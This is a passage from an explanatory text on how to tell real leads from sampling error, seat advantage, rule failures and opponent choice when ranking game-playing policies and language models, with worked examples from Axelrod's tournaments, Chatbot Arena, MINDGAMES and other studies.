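| Robust lottery | Any with pairwise results by group | Yes | Yes, if it does so in every plausible table | Smaller than for a maximal lottery in tests |
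| Deviation ratings | Any number of players | Yes | Yes, in two-player zero-sum games | Can be large |
| NashEval | Any with comparisons by context | No | Not guaranteed | Limited by the penalty |

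## Telling a consistent ordering from sampling error, seat advantage and rule failures

Every ranking method described so far starts from a table of results. Rerunning the tournament would change those results slightly, and some leads would disappear. Two policies have a consistent ordering if the same one stays ahead when the organiser resamples the games, changes the opponents, swaps the seats or scores the games in another reasonable way.

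An evaluator has to check the ordering pair by pair, because a tournament may reliably order some pairs of policies but not others. Suppose A is reliably ahead of C, but the results don't show whether B is better or worse than either. This gives only a partial order, with A above C and B's place unknown. Ranking them A, B, C would overstate the results, and calling all three tied would omit A's lead over C.

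An unresolved pair is also different from a tie. If the 95% interval for A's lead over B runs from −1 to +1 percentage points, the two are about equally good for most purposes. If it runs from −20 to +20, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether they are close or one is much better. A leaderboard hides this difference if it gives A and B a shared rank in both cases.

### How many games a small lead takes

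Suppose A beats B in 52% of games in the long run. Over n independent games without draws, the observed win rate has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For an observed 52% to exclude 50%,

1.96 × 0.5/√n < 0.02, so n > 2,401

But A will score below 52% about half the time, and the interval will then include 50%. So 2,401 games give only an even chance of confirming the lead. Raising that chance to 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors:

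(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n = 0.02, so n = 4,900

The number of games grows with the inverse square of the lead, so halving the lead quadruples the games.

| True win rate | Games for an 80% chance of confirming the lead |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 784 |
| 60% | 196 |
| 70% | 49 |

Many tournaments play far fewer games than this. Claude Haiku's 55% over twenty games against Claude Sonnet, for example, is good evidence that the handbook helped, but no evidence that Haiku had become the better player. If half of the games are drawn, the scores vary less, so half as many games will confirm the same lead in average score.

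Sampling error is harder to rule out when many pairs are tested at once. Twelve policies form 66 pairs, and even if all twelve were equally good, testing each pair at the 95% level would produce about three false leads on average. Dividing the 5% risk among the 66 pairs keeps the chance of any false lead to at most 5%, but it raises the number of games needed per pair from 4,900 to about 11,000.

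### From payoff error to ranking error

*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* analyzes how errors in the payoff table affect an alpha-Rank ranking. When α is very large, the ranking depends only on which of two policies earns more against a given opponent. Errors too small to change any of these comparisons leave the ranking exactly right. One wrong comparison reverses the direction in which the imagined population moves between two policies, which can change the scores of other policies too.

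Suppose that all payoffs lie between −M and M, and that any two policies a player might choose earn at least Δ apart against the same opponents. The paper proves that every answer is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if each combination of policies plays more than

8M² ln(2SK/δ) / Δ²

games, where K is the number of players and S the number of combinations. Ten policies in a two-player game form 100 combinations. If a win pays 1 and a loss −1, a difference of two points in win rate is a payoff gap of 0.04, and the formula then asks for about 45,000 games per combination at 95% confidence. This figure is a worst-case guarantee that covers all the comparisons at once. In simulations with ten soccer-playing agents and with three-player Kuhn poker, about 1,000 games per combination gave reasonably accurate rankings at less extreme settings of α.

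Organisers rarely know the gaps in advance, so the paper also gives an adaptive method. It keeps a confidence interval for every payoff, treats a comparison between two payoffs as settled once their intervals no longer overlap, and runs further games only for the rest. If two payoffs were exactly equal, the method would never stop, and small gaps can take a very large number of games to settle. With the ten soccer agents, which produce 900 comparisons, the stricter versions of the method used all 100,000 games they were allowed. For payoffs that are still uncertain at the end, another algorithm finds the highest and lowest score each policy could have with payoffs anywhere inside their intervals. Those ranges would be useful on a leaderboard.

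### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings of the same policies agree. Let C be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. The rankings W, X, Y, Z and X, W, Y, Z agree on five pairs out of six, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Swapping the top two policies lowers τ no more than swapping the bottom two, so two rankings with a high τ may still have different winners. The variant τ-b allows for ties by dividing C − D by √((P − T₁)(P − T₂)), where C and D are the numbers of pairs on which the rankings agree and disagree, P is the total number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking.

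In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used tau-b to test whether language models rank in the same order across board games. Their arena, which dates from October, has ten strategy games, including Splendor, Azul and Carcassonne. The 12 entrants combine nine models with four harnesses. They played 480 three-player matches, 48 in each game, and each entrant played 12 matches per game, four in each seat. An entrant's score is the share of its opponents that it finished ahead of, so first place is worth 1, second ½ and third 0.

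For each game, Zhang and colleagues ranked the entrants by their average score in the other nine games and compared that ranking with the one from the game itself. Tau-b between the two rankings averaged 0.664, and the nine-game ranking put 83.9% of pairs of entrants in the same order as the game's own ranking. Agreement was highest for Carcassonne, at 0.86, and lowest for Splendor, at 0.49.

Split-half reliability can help test whether Splendor calls for unusual skills. The method randomly divides one game's matches into two halves, ranks the entrants in each half and compares the rankings. Both halves come from the same game, so any disagreement is due to chance. Zhang and colleagues did this 2,000 times for every game.

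| Game | Agreement with the other nine games | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|---|
| Splendor | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Azul | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Carcassonne | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Harmonies | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Ark Nova | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Average of all ten | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The other nine games predict the Splendor ranking better than half of the Splendor matches predict the other half. This is possible because the nine-game ranking draws on 432 matches, while each half has only 24. Forty-eight matches give only a very rough ranking of the entrants in Splendor, so its low agreement with the other games is weak evidence that it differs from them. Ark Nova is the only game whose halves agree with each other more than the whole game agrees with the rest, even though the halves contain less data. This is only faint evidence of a real difference, because the agreement between halves ranged from 0.51 to 0.84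 across nine in ten of the random splits.

The same caution applies when the number of players changes. In additional matches, the rank correlation between two-player and three-player results was 0.70 in Brass: Birmingham and 0.07 in Splendor. Splendor may be a different contest with two players, but a ranking that is barely consistent within one format would not be expected to match the ranking in another. The mix of opponents also changed between the two formats.

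### Resampling whole matches

The bootstrap uses the matches already played to estimate how much a result would vary if the tournament were repeated. For a tournament of 48 matches, an evaluator draws 48 of them at random with replacement and recomputes the scores. Li and Wellman resampled seeds in the same way. After thousands of such resamples, the middle 95% of the recomputed values gives an interval for the result. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 resamples for each game.

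Each draw must resample whole matches, because results within a match depend on one another. If A finishes first, B cannot. With three equally good players, A's and B's scores in a match each have a variance of 1/6. Resampling their records separately would make the difference between their scores appear to have a variance of 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. The true variance, calculated from the six possible finishing orders, is 1/2. The interval for A's lead would therefore be 18% too narrow if the two always played in the same matches. In a two-player game, where every win for A is a loss for B, it would be 29% too narrow.

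Resampling single decisions is far worse. A typical Ark Nova match in the arena has 473 decisions. Labelling each decision with the match's result and resampling the decisions would count 48 results as nearly 23,000 and make the intervals about 22 times too narrow.

Sometimes even a single match is too small a unit to resample. Two games played from the same deal with the seats swapped are affected by the same luck, so each resample should include both or neither. Zhang and colleagues followed this rule when they compared harnesses, resampling whole sets of matches that shared a random seed.

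In the main arena, GPT-5.6 Sol came first and second with two different harnesses, at 75.6% and 75.4%. The interval for the difference runs from −8.6 to 9.3 points, so the order of the two is unresolved. The 95% intervals overlap for all 11 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard, but they don't overlap for 46 of the 66 pairs overall. The arena therefore establishes the order of most pairs, but not a full ranking.

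To compare two scores, it is better to bootstrap their difference than to check whether their intervals overlap, which is stricter than necessary. The interval for Qwen3.8-Max's score was 64.5% to 75.7% with the harness Qwen Code and 51.9% to 64.7% with OpenCode. These intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference runs from 3.2 to 20.5 points, which excludes zero.

Bootstrapping can also understate the agreement between games. When Zhang and colleagues resampled the matches and recomputed the average agreement, nearly all the values fell between 0.48 and 0.64, below the original 0.66. Each resampling adds to the noise already in the data, and noise lowers agreement. They rightly decline to call this range a confidence interval.

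### Changing the harness

The effect of a harness can also depend on the game. Switching Qwen3.8-Max from OpenCode to Qwen Code raised its score by an average of 11.9 points over the ten games, but the change ranged from a gain of 42 points in The Castles of Burgundy to a loss of 33 in Ark Nova. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice between OpenCode and Codex made almost no difference on average.

In the main arena, the two versions of a model met different samples of opponents. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran separate studies in which both versions played from the same seat, with the same random seed and against the same opponents. In Splendor, Qwen3.8-Max scored 33.3% with OpenCode and 91.7% with Qwen Code, and it did better with Qwen Code in all six scenarios. If the two versions were equally good, the same one would do better in all six with probability 2/64, or 3%. Correcting for the four such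 comparisons they made raises this to 12.5%. The effect looks large, but six scenarios are too few to be sure of it.

Another of these studies suggests that changing the harness can reverse the order of two models. DeepSeek V4 Flash led Qwen3.8-Flash 58.3% to 33.3% with OpenCode but trailed it 58.3% to 63.9% with Qwen Code. The estimated swing of 31 points has an interval from −6 to 69, so chance could account for it.

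### Two votes out of 57,477

Another check is to find the fewest results that would have to be deleted to change the winner. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to votes from Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena. The votes are human preferences rather than game results, but the site turns them into a ranking with the same Bradley–Terry model that game tournaments use.

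Huang and colleagues estimate how much each vote contributes to the rating gap between two models, delete the votes that contribute most, and fit the ratings again, because trying every possible set of deletions would take far too long. If the order changes, the ranking is certainly fragile, but it may be fragile even if the order stays the same, because the search may have missed a set of votes whose deletion would change it.

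Deleting two of 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. One version of GPT-4 (0125-preview) had led another (1106-preview). Both deleted votes were losses by 1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th, and without them it came first. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five.

| Data | Results deleted to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
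| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by a language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Professional tennis matches | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench holds up better because experts judged answers to carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and with fewer models, the leader is less likely to have a close rival.

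The share of games that must be deleted to reverse an ordering mostly reflects how big the lead is, not how sure one can be of it. If A beats B in 5,200 of 10,000 games, deleting 401 of A's wins, or 4% of the games, reverses the order. If A wins 60 of 100, it takes 21 deletions, or 21%. The second lead takes a larger share of deletions to reverse but is less certain, because it is only two standard errors from even, while the first is four.

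A model compared with equally good rivals in 5,000 votes will win about 2,500 of them, with a standard deviation of about 35. A lead that disappears when two votes are deleted is far smaller than this, so the data didn't settle which model should rank first. Deleting the votes that affect the ranking most is a much harsher test than random resampling, and failing it doesn't show that the rest of the ranking is unreliable.

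### Seats and roles

More games reduce sampling error, but they make a seat advantage look like skill. Suppose two equally good policies play Dark Hex, where the first mover won 61.6% of games at Game Arena, and A happens to move first in 60% of their games. At those odds, A's expected win rate is

0.6 × 61.6% + 0.4 × 38.4% = 52.3%

After 4,900 games, this false lead would probably pass the test for a real lead. Mirroring every episode would remove the false lead, and Game Arena's scheduler can do this.

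Hidden roles create the same problem. In Secret Mafia, one of the games in the *MINDGAMES* contest, two of the six players are secretly the Mafia and the other four are on the village side. Policies generally won more often as Mafia than in other roles, whereas no role in Codenames had a systematic advantage. A policy that wins 90% of its games as Mafia and 60% on the village side should win 70% overall if it is Mafia in a third of its games, as expected by chance, but 75% if it is Mafia in half of them. The contest's organisers recommend publishing win rates for each role next to the overall figure.

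### When opponents break the rules

A policy can also climb a ranking because its opponents make illegal moves. The *MINDGAMES* organisers audited their contest for this in May 2026. Its 944 agents had played 29,571 games, 4,264 of them in the final stage. Both the consequences of an invalid move and the share of games with at least one varied by type of game.

| Game | Consequence of an invalid move | Open stage | Final stage |
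|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | The software plays "cooperate" instead | 0% | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | Two in a row lose the game | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| Codenames | An illegal clue loses the game at once | 85.4% | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | Two invalid votes in a row eliminate the player; the software corrects invalid doctor and detective moves | 77.9% | 50.3% |

The organisers point out that the zero for the prisoner's dilemma is partly an artefact, because the software silently replaced every invalid move with cooperation. This also benefits players that betray an opponent who cannot follow the format.

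Errors affected Secret Mafia most seriously. In the division for open models of under 9 billion parameters, the winning agent made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while opponents made errors in 129. In 61 of those games, an opponent's error ended the game or removed a player. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the normal 8 to 12, which left little time for deduction or deceit. The organisers conclude that the Mafia ranking mostly reflects who survived other agents' failures.

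One unreliable player can spoil a six-player game for the other five. If each player independently made an error in 11% of games, about half of all games would contain at least one error. In this division the errors were much more concentrated, and the fifth-placed agent alone made an error in 111 of its 132 games.

Discarding the affected games would leave little data. In Secret Mafia, each of the top five agents in the division would have a single game left. In Codenames, the three leading agents in the same division would keep between 27 and 31 of their 69 games, and a win rate over 30 games has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Discarding games may also introduce a bias, because long games give players more chances to err and so would be discarded more often. Preventing errors is better, for instance by offering a menu of legal moves, though this changes the harness and therefore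 the policies under test.

The organisers advise reading a ranking as a measure of robustness to others' failures instead of strategic skill when more than about 30% of games contain an error and the median game that ends early stops before half its expected length. Secret Mafia meets both conditions. Codenames meets only the first, because its early endings come later relative to the normal length of a game, and the organisers describe its ranking as a mixture of skill and error avoidance. These thresholds are sensible rules of thumb, but they come from the same four games they are used to classify, and a game whose software hides errors will never trigger the warning.

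For future comparisons, the organisers released a frozen pool of opponents called MG-Ref. It contains three agents for Colonel Blotto, the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, and four for Secret Mafia, chosen for high ratings and low error rates. A new agent plays 198 games against them, in a fixed schedule that balances seats and roles:

- 30 games of Colonel Blotto
- 36 of the prisoner's dilemma
- 36 of Codenames
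- 96 of Secret Mafia

Only the newcomer's rating changes, so two agents tested a year apart will have faced the same opposition. The report on each newcomer must list its errors separately from its opponents' errors. However, the schedule is short, and thirty games of Colonel Blotto leave a 95% interval of about 18 percentage points on each side of an even score. The four Mafia agents were also chosen partly using a ranking that, according to the audit, readers should distrust.

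### What counts as winning

Even with balanced seats and legal moves, the winner can depend on how the organiser scores the games. In the open division of the *MINDGAMES* contest, the agent with the highest TrueSkill rating in Colonel Blotto had won 78% of its 162 games, while the agent in second place had won 97% of its 31. Unlike a plain win rate, TrueSkill accounts for the strength of opponents, so both orders are defensible. The margins of error on the two ratings also overlap.

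In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to compete by writing prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their prompts. In a round robin of about 120,000 negotiations, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The organisers measured how much value each agent claimed for itself, how much the two sides created together, how satisfied the counterpart was, and how many turns the agents took to reach a deal.

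The agent that claimed the most value was prompted to trick counterparts into revealing their bargaining positions, then press for terms close to those positions. It ranked in the bottom 4% for counterpart satisfaction. A different agent did best on value claimed, value created and counterpart satisfaction combined. Its prompt had it analyse both sides' interests before the talks and protected that analysis against tricks by the other side. This agent reached a deal in 81% of negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, 99th for value created and 97th for satisfaction.

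The other agents gave the satisfaction scores. Vaccaro and colleagues also had people negotiate with the agents, and their ratings correlated with the agents' ratings at 0.54. This suggests that the scores carry some information about how people would feel, but they are far from a substitute for asking people.

Vaccaro and colleagues used a bootstrap to decide how many negotiations to run. They took 200 trial negotiations for each prompt, simulated 1,000 competitions at various sizes by drawing from those results, and looked for the size at which the same prompt won at least 95% of the time. Between 100 and 200 negotiations per prompt were usually enough. But the simulation treats the trial results as each prompt's true performance, so it shows only how large a contest must be to reproduce the leader of the trials. If that prompt led by luck, drawing more results won't correct the error.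 Their later analysis accounted for the links between negotiations that involve the same pair or the same agent, which gave wider and more realistic margins of error.

Even on a single measure such as points earned, the ranking of two agents can reverse depending on whether failed negotiations count. Vaccaro and colleagues used a language model to score each prompt for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. In the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading one issue for another, agents with warm prompts earned more points than cold ones over all negotiations, but fewer in those that ended in a deal. This happened because warm agents reached agreement more often. Suppose a cold agent gets 60 points per deal and closes half of its negotiations, while a warm one gets 50 points per deal and closes 80%. The cold agent leads by 60 to 50 if points are averaged over deals,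 but the warm one leads by 40 to 30 if failed negotiations count as zero.

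## How the choice of opponents changes the ranking

A policy's average score depends partly on which other policies entered. Resampling the games shows how much luck affects a ranking, but it can't show the effect of the opponents because every resample keeps the same ones. The best-known example of the opponents' effect is a pair of tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

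### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod's first tournament used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The entrants were 14 programs by researchers and one that chose at random. Each played 200-round matches against every entrant, including a copy of itself, and the highest average score won. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published an analysis of this result and held a second tournament with 63 programs, which tit for tat also won. Many readers concluded that it was a good general-purpose strategy.

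*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) argues that the result depended on how Axelrod designed the tournaments. The top eight programs in the first one were all "nice", meaning they never defected first. Against one another their totals ranged only from 4,789 to 4,794 points, so the other seven programs decided their order. Axelrod called two of those seven, Graaskamp and Downing, kingmakers because they did not do well themselves but largely determined which of the nice programs ranked highest.

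The published scores are detailed enough to recalculate the ranking without the kingmakers. The table gives average points per match for four of the nice programs.

| Program | Full field | Without Graaskamp | Without Downing | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 504.5 | 497.9 | 497.9 | 490.3 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500.5 | 514.1 | 493.3 | 507.4 |
| Nydegger | 485.9 | 489.6 | 509.3 | 515.2 |
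| Stein and Rapoport | 477.7 | 489.1 | 497.6 | 511.3 |

Tit for tat scored 597 against each of the two kingmakers, Graaskamp and Downing. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program scored only 310 against Graaskamp, and Nydegger's scored only 158 against Downing. Each of those two programs would have won the tournament without the kingmaker it scored poorly against. If both kingmakers are removed, tit for tat drops to eighth, but removing any one of the other 12 programs leaves it in first place. Its victory wasn't a fluke, because coping with awkward opponents is part of playing well, but it depended on two of the fifteen opponents.

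Rapoport and colleagues also changed the format by dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five, in all 756,756 possible ways, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program (42% of the time) but won only 11% of these tournaments, compared with 30% for Tideman and Chieruzzi's program. This difference in wins is weaker evidence than it looks, because nice programs took about 85% of the places in the finals and score within a few points of one another, so tiny differences decided many of the finals.

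When Rapoport and colleagues ranked the programs by the number of opponents they outscored, tit for tat came last because it outscored none. It defects only in reply to a defection, so it can never finish a match ahead. Across all the programs, the rank correlation between points and number of opponents outscored was −0.10. But Axelrod had told entrants to maximise points, so this ranking uses a goal they were not given.

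### Rerunning the second tournament

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving programs from that tournament running again. Some programs make random choices, and Axelrod had each pair play only five matches, so luck affected his result. In 25,000 reruns, tit for tat won 63% of the time and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's program plays much like tit for tat, but it can escape runs of mutual retaliation and stops cooperating with opponents that seem random or hostile. The original runner-up, Champion, fell to 12th. Its surviving code fails to reset a counter between matches. Knight and colleagues corrected this but could not tell whether the error had affected the original result.

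No code survives from the first tournament. A reconstruction described on the blog Un peu de math produced a different winner, a program by Grofman that also tends to cooperate.

The field in the second tournament suited tit for tat. Entrants knew it had won the first, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. On average, the programs cooperated in 75% of rounds. Knight and colleagues tested how much the choice of opponents mattered by adding up to four strategies from a modern library of 209, in every possible combination. The table shows how often the two leading programs won.

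| Strategies added | Tit for tat | Borufsen's program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 75% | 22% |

A few newcomers seldom dislodge tit for tat if the rest of the field stays the same. The jump from 63% to 85% with one newcomer probably reflects less luck, because each match was repeated 250 times for these results. But when all 209 strategies joined, strategies that computers had optimised for the game took most of the top places. Borufsen's program, the best of the original entries, came 16th. It also finished ahead of tit for tat when only the original programs played and 1% of moves were flipped at random. Knight and colleagues point out that this test is a little unfair, since the entrants might have written more forgiving programs if they had known about the errors.

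In a large field, some entrants may also test a policy in much the same way as others. Axelrod found that scores against five of the programs predicted the overall scores well, accounting for 96% of the variation in the rerun. An organiser would learn very little from adding a sixty-fourth program that resembles the others.

### The Southampton entries

Entrants can also change the field of opponents on purpose. A prisoner's dilemma tournament in 2004 allowed teams to submit several programs each, and a team from the University of Southampton submitted about 60 of the 223. Its programs opened with a prearranged sequence of moves that let them recognise one another. When two of them met, one then cooperated every time while the other defected and collected 5 points a round. They defected against other teams' programs to keep those programs' scores down. Southampton took the top three places,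 and many of its programs that had cooperated to raise the others' scores finished near the bottom.

A few generous opponents greatly raise a program's average score. If a fifth of its opponents give it 5 points a round, it averages 3 points even if it earns only 2.5 from everyone else, which matches what two programs earn by always cooperating with each other. Rating methods that cancel the effect of exact clones wouldn't solve this, because the helpers and the programs they help play differently.

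The winning programs followed the rules and did what the scoring rewarded, but their rank is weak evidence of how they would do in a field without their helpers. Rapoport and colleagues report that, in the same tournament, points and the number of opponents beaten had a rank correlation of −0.45.

### Training opponents and outside opponents

Policies meet one set of opponents in training and another in the tournament. *Alpha-Kitten* examined how the training opponents affect tournament results in the two-player card game Exploding Kittens. Players hold hidden cards and draw from a shuffled pile, and whoever draws the Exploding Kitten without a Defuse card loses.

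The study compared five training recipes. In four of them, a network first learned to copy six teachers. It then played 1.25 million games in a league made up of fixed opponents and its own earlier versions. The recipes differed as follows:

- A copied teachers from five learning algorithms and a rule-based bot.
- A-plus was identical, except that it reserved at least 40% of its choices of opponent for fixed opponents.
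- B-grpo copied six stages of one algorithm, GRPO.
- B-ppo copied six stages of another, PPO.
- D copied no teachers, and its only fixed opponent was a player that moved at random.

Each recipe produced two training runs with different update rules. The evaluation took 1.33 million games, with the players alternating seats. After qualifying rounds, 50 policies played 500 games per pair, and the 20 highest-rated then played 2,000 games per pair in a playoff. Those 20 also played against four outsiders: the random player, the rule-based bot and two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B.

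| Recipe | Policies in playoff | Wins against language models | Wins against random player | Wins against rule-based bot | Average playoff rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 3 | 92.7% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| B-grpo | 9 | 88.4% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
| D | 2 | 87.6% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 10.0 |
| B-ppo | 1 | 87.0% | 85.9% | 91.0% | 18.0 |
| A | 5 | 85.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |

A-plus did best against all the outsiders, but its policies averaged 17.7th of 20 in the playoff. Across the 20 policies, playoff rank was almost unrelated to rank against the language models (correlation −0.12). A and A-plus differ in a single setting, which makes them the most informative comparison. *Alpha-Kitten* suggests that a policy that mostly plays its own earlier versions learns to beat similar players, while one that regularly plays fixed opponents learns to handle unfamiliar play. The study did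 not test this explanation, which it could have done by trying several values of the 40% setting.

The outside opponents were also weak. Qwen3-30B won half its games against the random player, and Gemma-4-31B won 66%. Both models rarely used the game's strongest move, which passes an attack back with two extra turns, even though their instructions explained it. So A-plus may just be the best recipe for beating weak players. A-plus had also trained against the random player and the rule-based bot, so only the language models were new to it.

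The playoff ranks have a similar weakness. All nine B-grpo policies are saved versions from a single training run, so a recipe that does badly against that run can be penalized for it up to nine times. The three A-plus policies also share one run, and the study used only one random seed. The reversal appears among these policies, but it would take more runs to show that the recipe causes it.

The study also found that a varied set of teachers did not produce a better student. Before league play, the network that had copied six different teachers was 101 Elo points weaker than the best teacher. After league play, the B-grpo policies ranked above those from recipe A, though the two recipes differed in their league opponents as well as their teachers.

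### Games won and opponents beaten

The scoring rule also changed the leader. Among the 50 policies, one from recipe A had the highest Bradley–Terry rating and won 58.5% of its games, but it ranked eighth by opponents beaten. It beat 38 of its 49 opponents, whereas the best B-grpo policy won 57.0% of its games and beat 47. The recipe A policy won 76% of games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest, so high win rates against some opponents made up for losses to others. In the playoff, it ranked second by games won but ninth by opponents beaten, with 8 of 19.

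*Alpha-Kitten* also reports that 15% of the groups of three among the top 20 were cycles. Luck could account for much of this, because a win rate measured over 500 games has a standard error of about 2 percentage points and many of these policies are closely matched. If the better policy came out ahead in only four out of five pairings, luck alone would turn about 16% of groups into cycles.

In 26 of the 190 pairings among the top 20 policies, the lower-rated policy won clearly enough for the 95% interval to exclude an even score. If the higher-rated policy were always at least as good, luck should produce no more than about five such reversals. A single rating therefore doesn't describe these policies accurately, but it's less certain how many of them beat one another in a circle.

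### A study where opponents hardly mattered

He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SOCIALGYM*, found that the ranking depended much less on the choice of opponents. They had ten language models play 22 social games, including bargaining, bluffing and hidden-role games such as Werewolves. Every model played every role, always against other models. The ratings cover the 18 competitive games, and each is based on about 3,700 comparisons with other players. The smallest model had 1.7 billion parameters. The strongest was GPT-5-mini, so the study doesn't cover the best current models.

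To check whether the ratings depended on opponents, He and colleagues kept the opponents' ratings fixed and refitted each model's rating three times, using only its games against the top three, the middle four or the bottom three models. The ratings moved by 8 Elo points on average, or about one percentage point in an even pairing. Each group supplied somewhere over 1,000 comparisons, and with that many, sampling error alone would produce shifts of about this size. They also divided each model's opponents into stronger, similar and weaker ones. In 21 of the 25 resulting groups, the model's win rate was within 2 percentage points of the Elo prediction. (For GPT-5-mini, which had only weaker opponents, agreement was almost guaranteed because the ratings are fitted to total wins.)

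The choice of games affected the ranking far more than the choice of opponents did. The table compares each game family's ranking with the overall one. The last column gives the correlation expected if the two rankings differed only through noise.

| Family | Competitive games | Rank correlation with overall order | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden roles | 6 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Social strategy | 2 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
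| Matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Bluffing | 4 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Economic games | 2 | 0.04 | 0.82 |

The ranking in the hidden-role games matches the overall ranking partly because those games make up 43% of the episodes. Giving each family of games equal weight still produced nearly the same overall ranking, with a correlation of 0.96, but this check did not change the mix of opponents.

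In the matrix games, the median model was only 10 Elo points better than a player that moved at random. In some of these games, such as rock-paper-scissors, no strategy can beat random play on average.

One result suggests that opponents may affect rankings within a single game. Qwen3-1.7B, the lowest-rated model overall, ranked first in Sheriff, in which a sheriff decides whether to inspect merchants' bags or accept their bribes. As sheriff, it inspected about four-fifths of all bags, while most of the other models smuggled heavily as merchants. Inspecting so often would presumably work less well against honest merchants.

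### Why the two studies may disagree

Pooling many games can hide the effect of opponents. Suppose a model's rating predicts that it will win half its matches against strong opponents, but it wins 60% in one game and 40% in another. The pooled result is 50%, which matches the prediction even though the rating is wrong for both games. He and colleagues pooled 18 games for their opponent check, and *Alpha-Kitten* used one.

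Grouping opponents by strength can also hide the differences in style that produce cycles. A model that beats one of the top three opponents and loses to another may still have the expected total against all three.

The ten language models were also further apart in skill than the card players. The first was 200 Elo points above the last, which corresponds to a 76% win rate, while the Exploding Kittens champion won only 54.5% of its playoff games. When policies are so closely matched, a small advantage against particular opponents can move one of them several places. Finally, the card players had trained for one game against particular leagues, which gave them a chance to specialise, whereas the language models were general-purpose.

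These differences make the two results compatible, since ratings over a broad set of games can be stable even if rankings of similar specialists in one game are not. He et al. could test the first of these explanations by repeating their opponent check for each game separately, although 54 episodes per model in most games would leave wide margins of error.

### Removing an entrant

Leaderboards lose entrants when companies retire old models. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, measured how removing an entrant changes the ranks of those that remain. In each of seven data sets, they estimated which entrant had the most influence on the ranking, deleted all its matches and refitted the Bradley–Terry ratings.

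| Data | Share of matches deleted | Entrants that changed rank | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 6.2% | 28 | 10 places |
| NBA basketball | 0.5% | 27 | 13 places |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by a language model | 6.2% | 25 | 5 places |
| WebDev Arena | 23.2% | 5 | 2 places |
| Vision Arena | 14.1% | 2 | 2 places |
| Professional tennis | 24.1% | 2 | 2 places |
| MT-Bench | 30.3% | 0 | none |

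The figure of 28 comes from human votes on 64 language models and describes the most influential model, not a typical one. Counting every model that moves also makes the change look bigger than it is. Kendall's tau fell by only 0.03, which means about 29 of the 1,953 pairs among the other 63 models changed order. The top ten changed considerably, however, with five reported changes in its membership.

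If results followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, removing an entrant would change only the amount of sampling error. In real data, the removed entrant may have been an unusually good or bad opponent for particular rivals, or the main link between entrants that seldom met. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that an entrant's number of connections best predicted its influence. A full round robin avoids missing links, but kingmakers can still affect the rankings, as Axelrod's first tournament shows.

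### One baseline for everyone

Some evaluations save money by comparing every policy with one fixed opponent. AlpacaEval, for example, uses a language model to compare each model's answers with those of a single baseline model, then ranks the models by win rate. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) ranked 20 models this way 20 times, using each model as the baseline once. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, two of the rankings put 61% of the models in the same position.

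The ranking changed with the baseline even though the models' overall win rates contained no cycles, because the margins between models were not additive. For instance, GPT-4 Turbo was level with GPT-4o, but it beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, while GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Either GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o could therefore rank higher, depending on the baseline.

A baseline much stronger or weaker than the entrants also makes them hard to tell apart. Suppose two policies are 50 Elo points apart. Against a baseline rated the same as the weaker policy, they should win about 50% and 57% of games. Against a baseline rated 600 points above the weaker policy, they should win about 3.1% and 4.0%, and it would take far more games to tell which is better.

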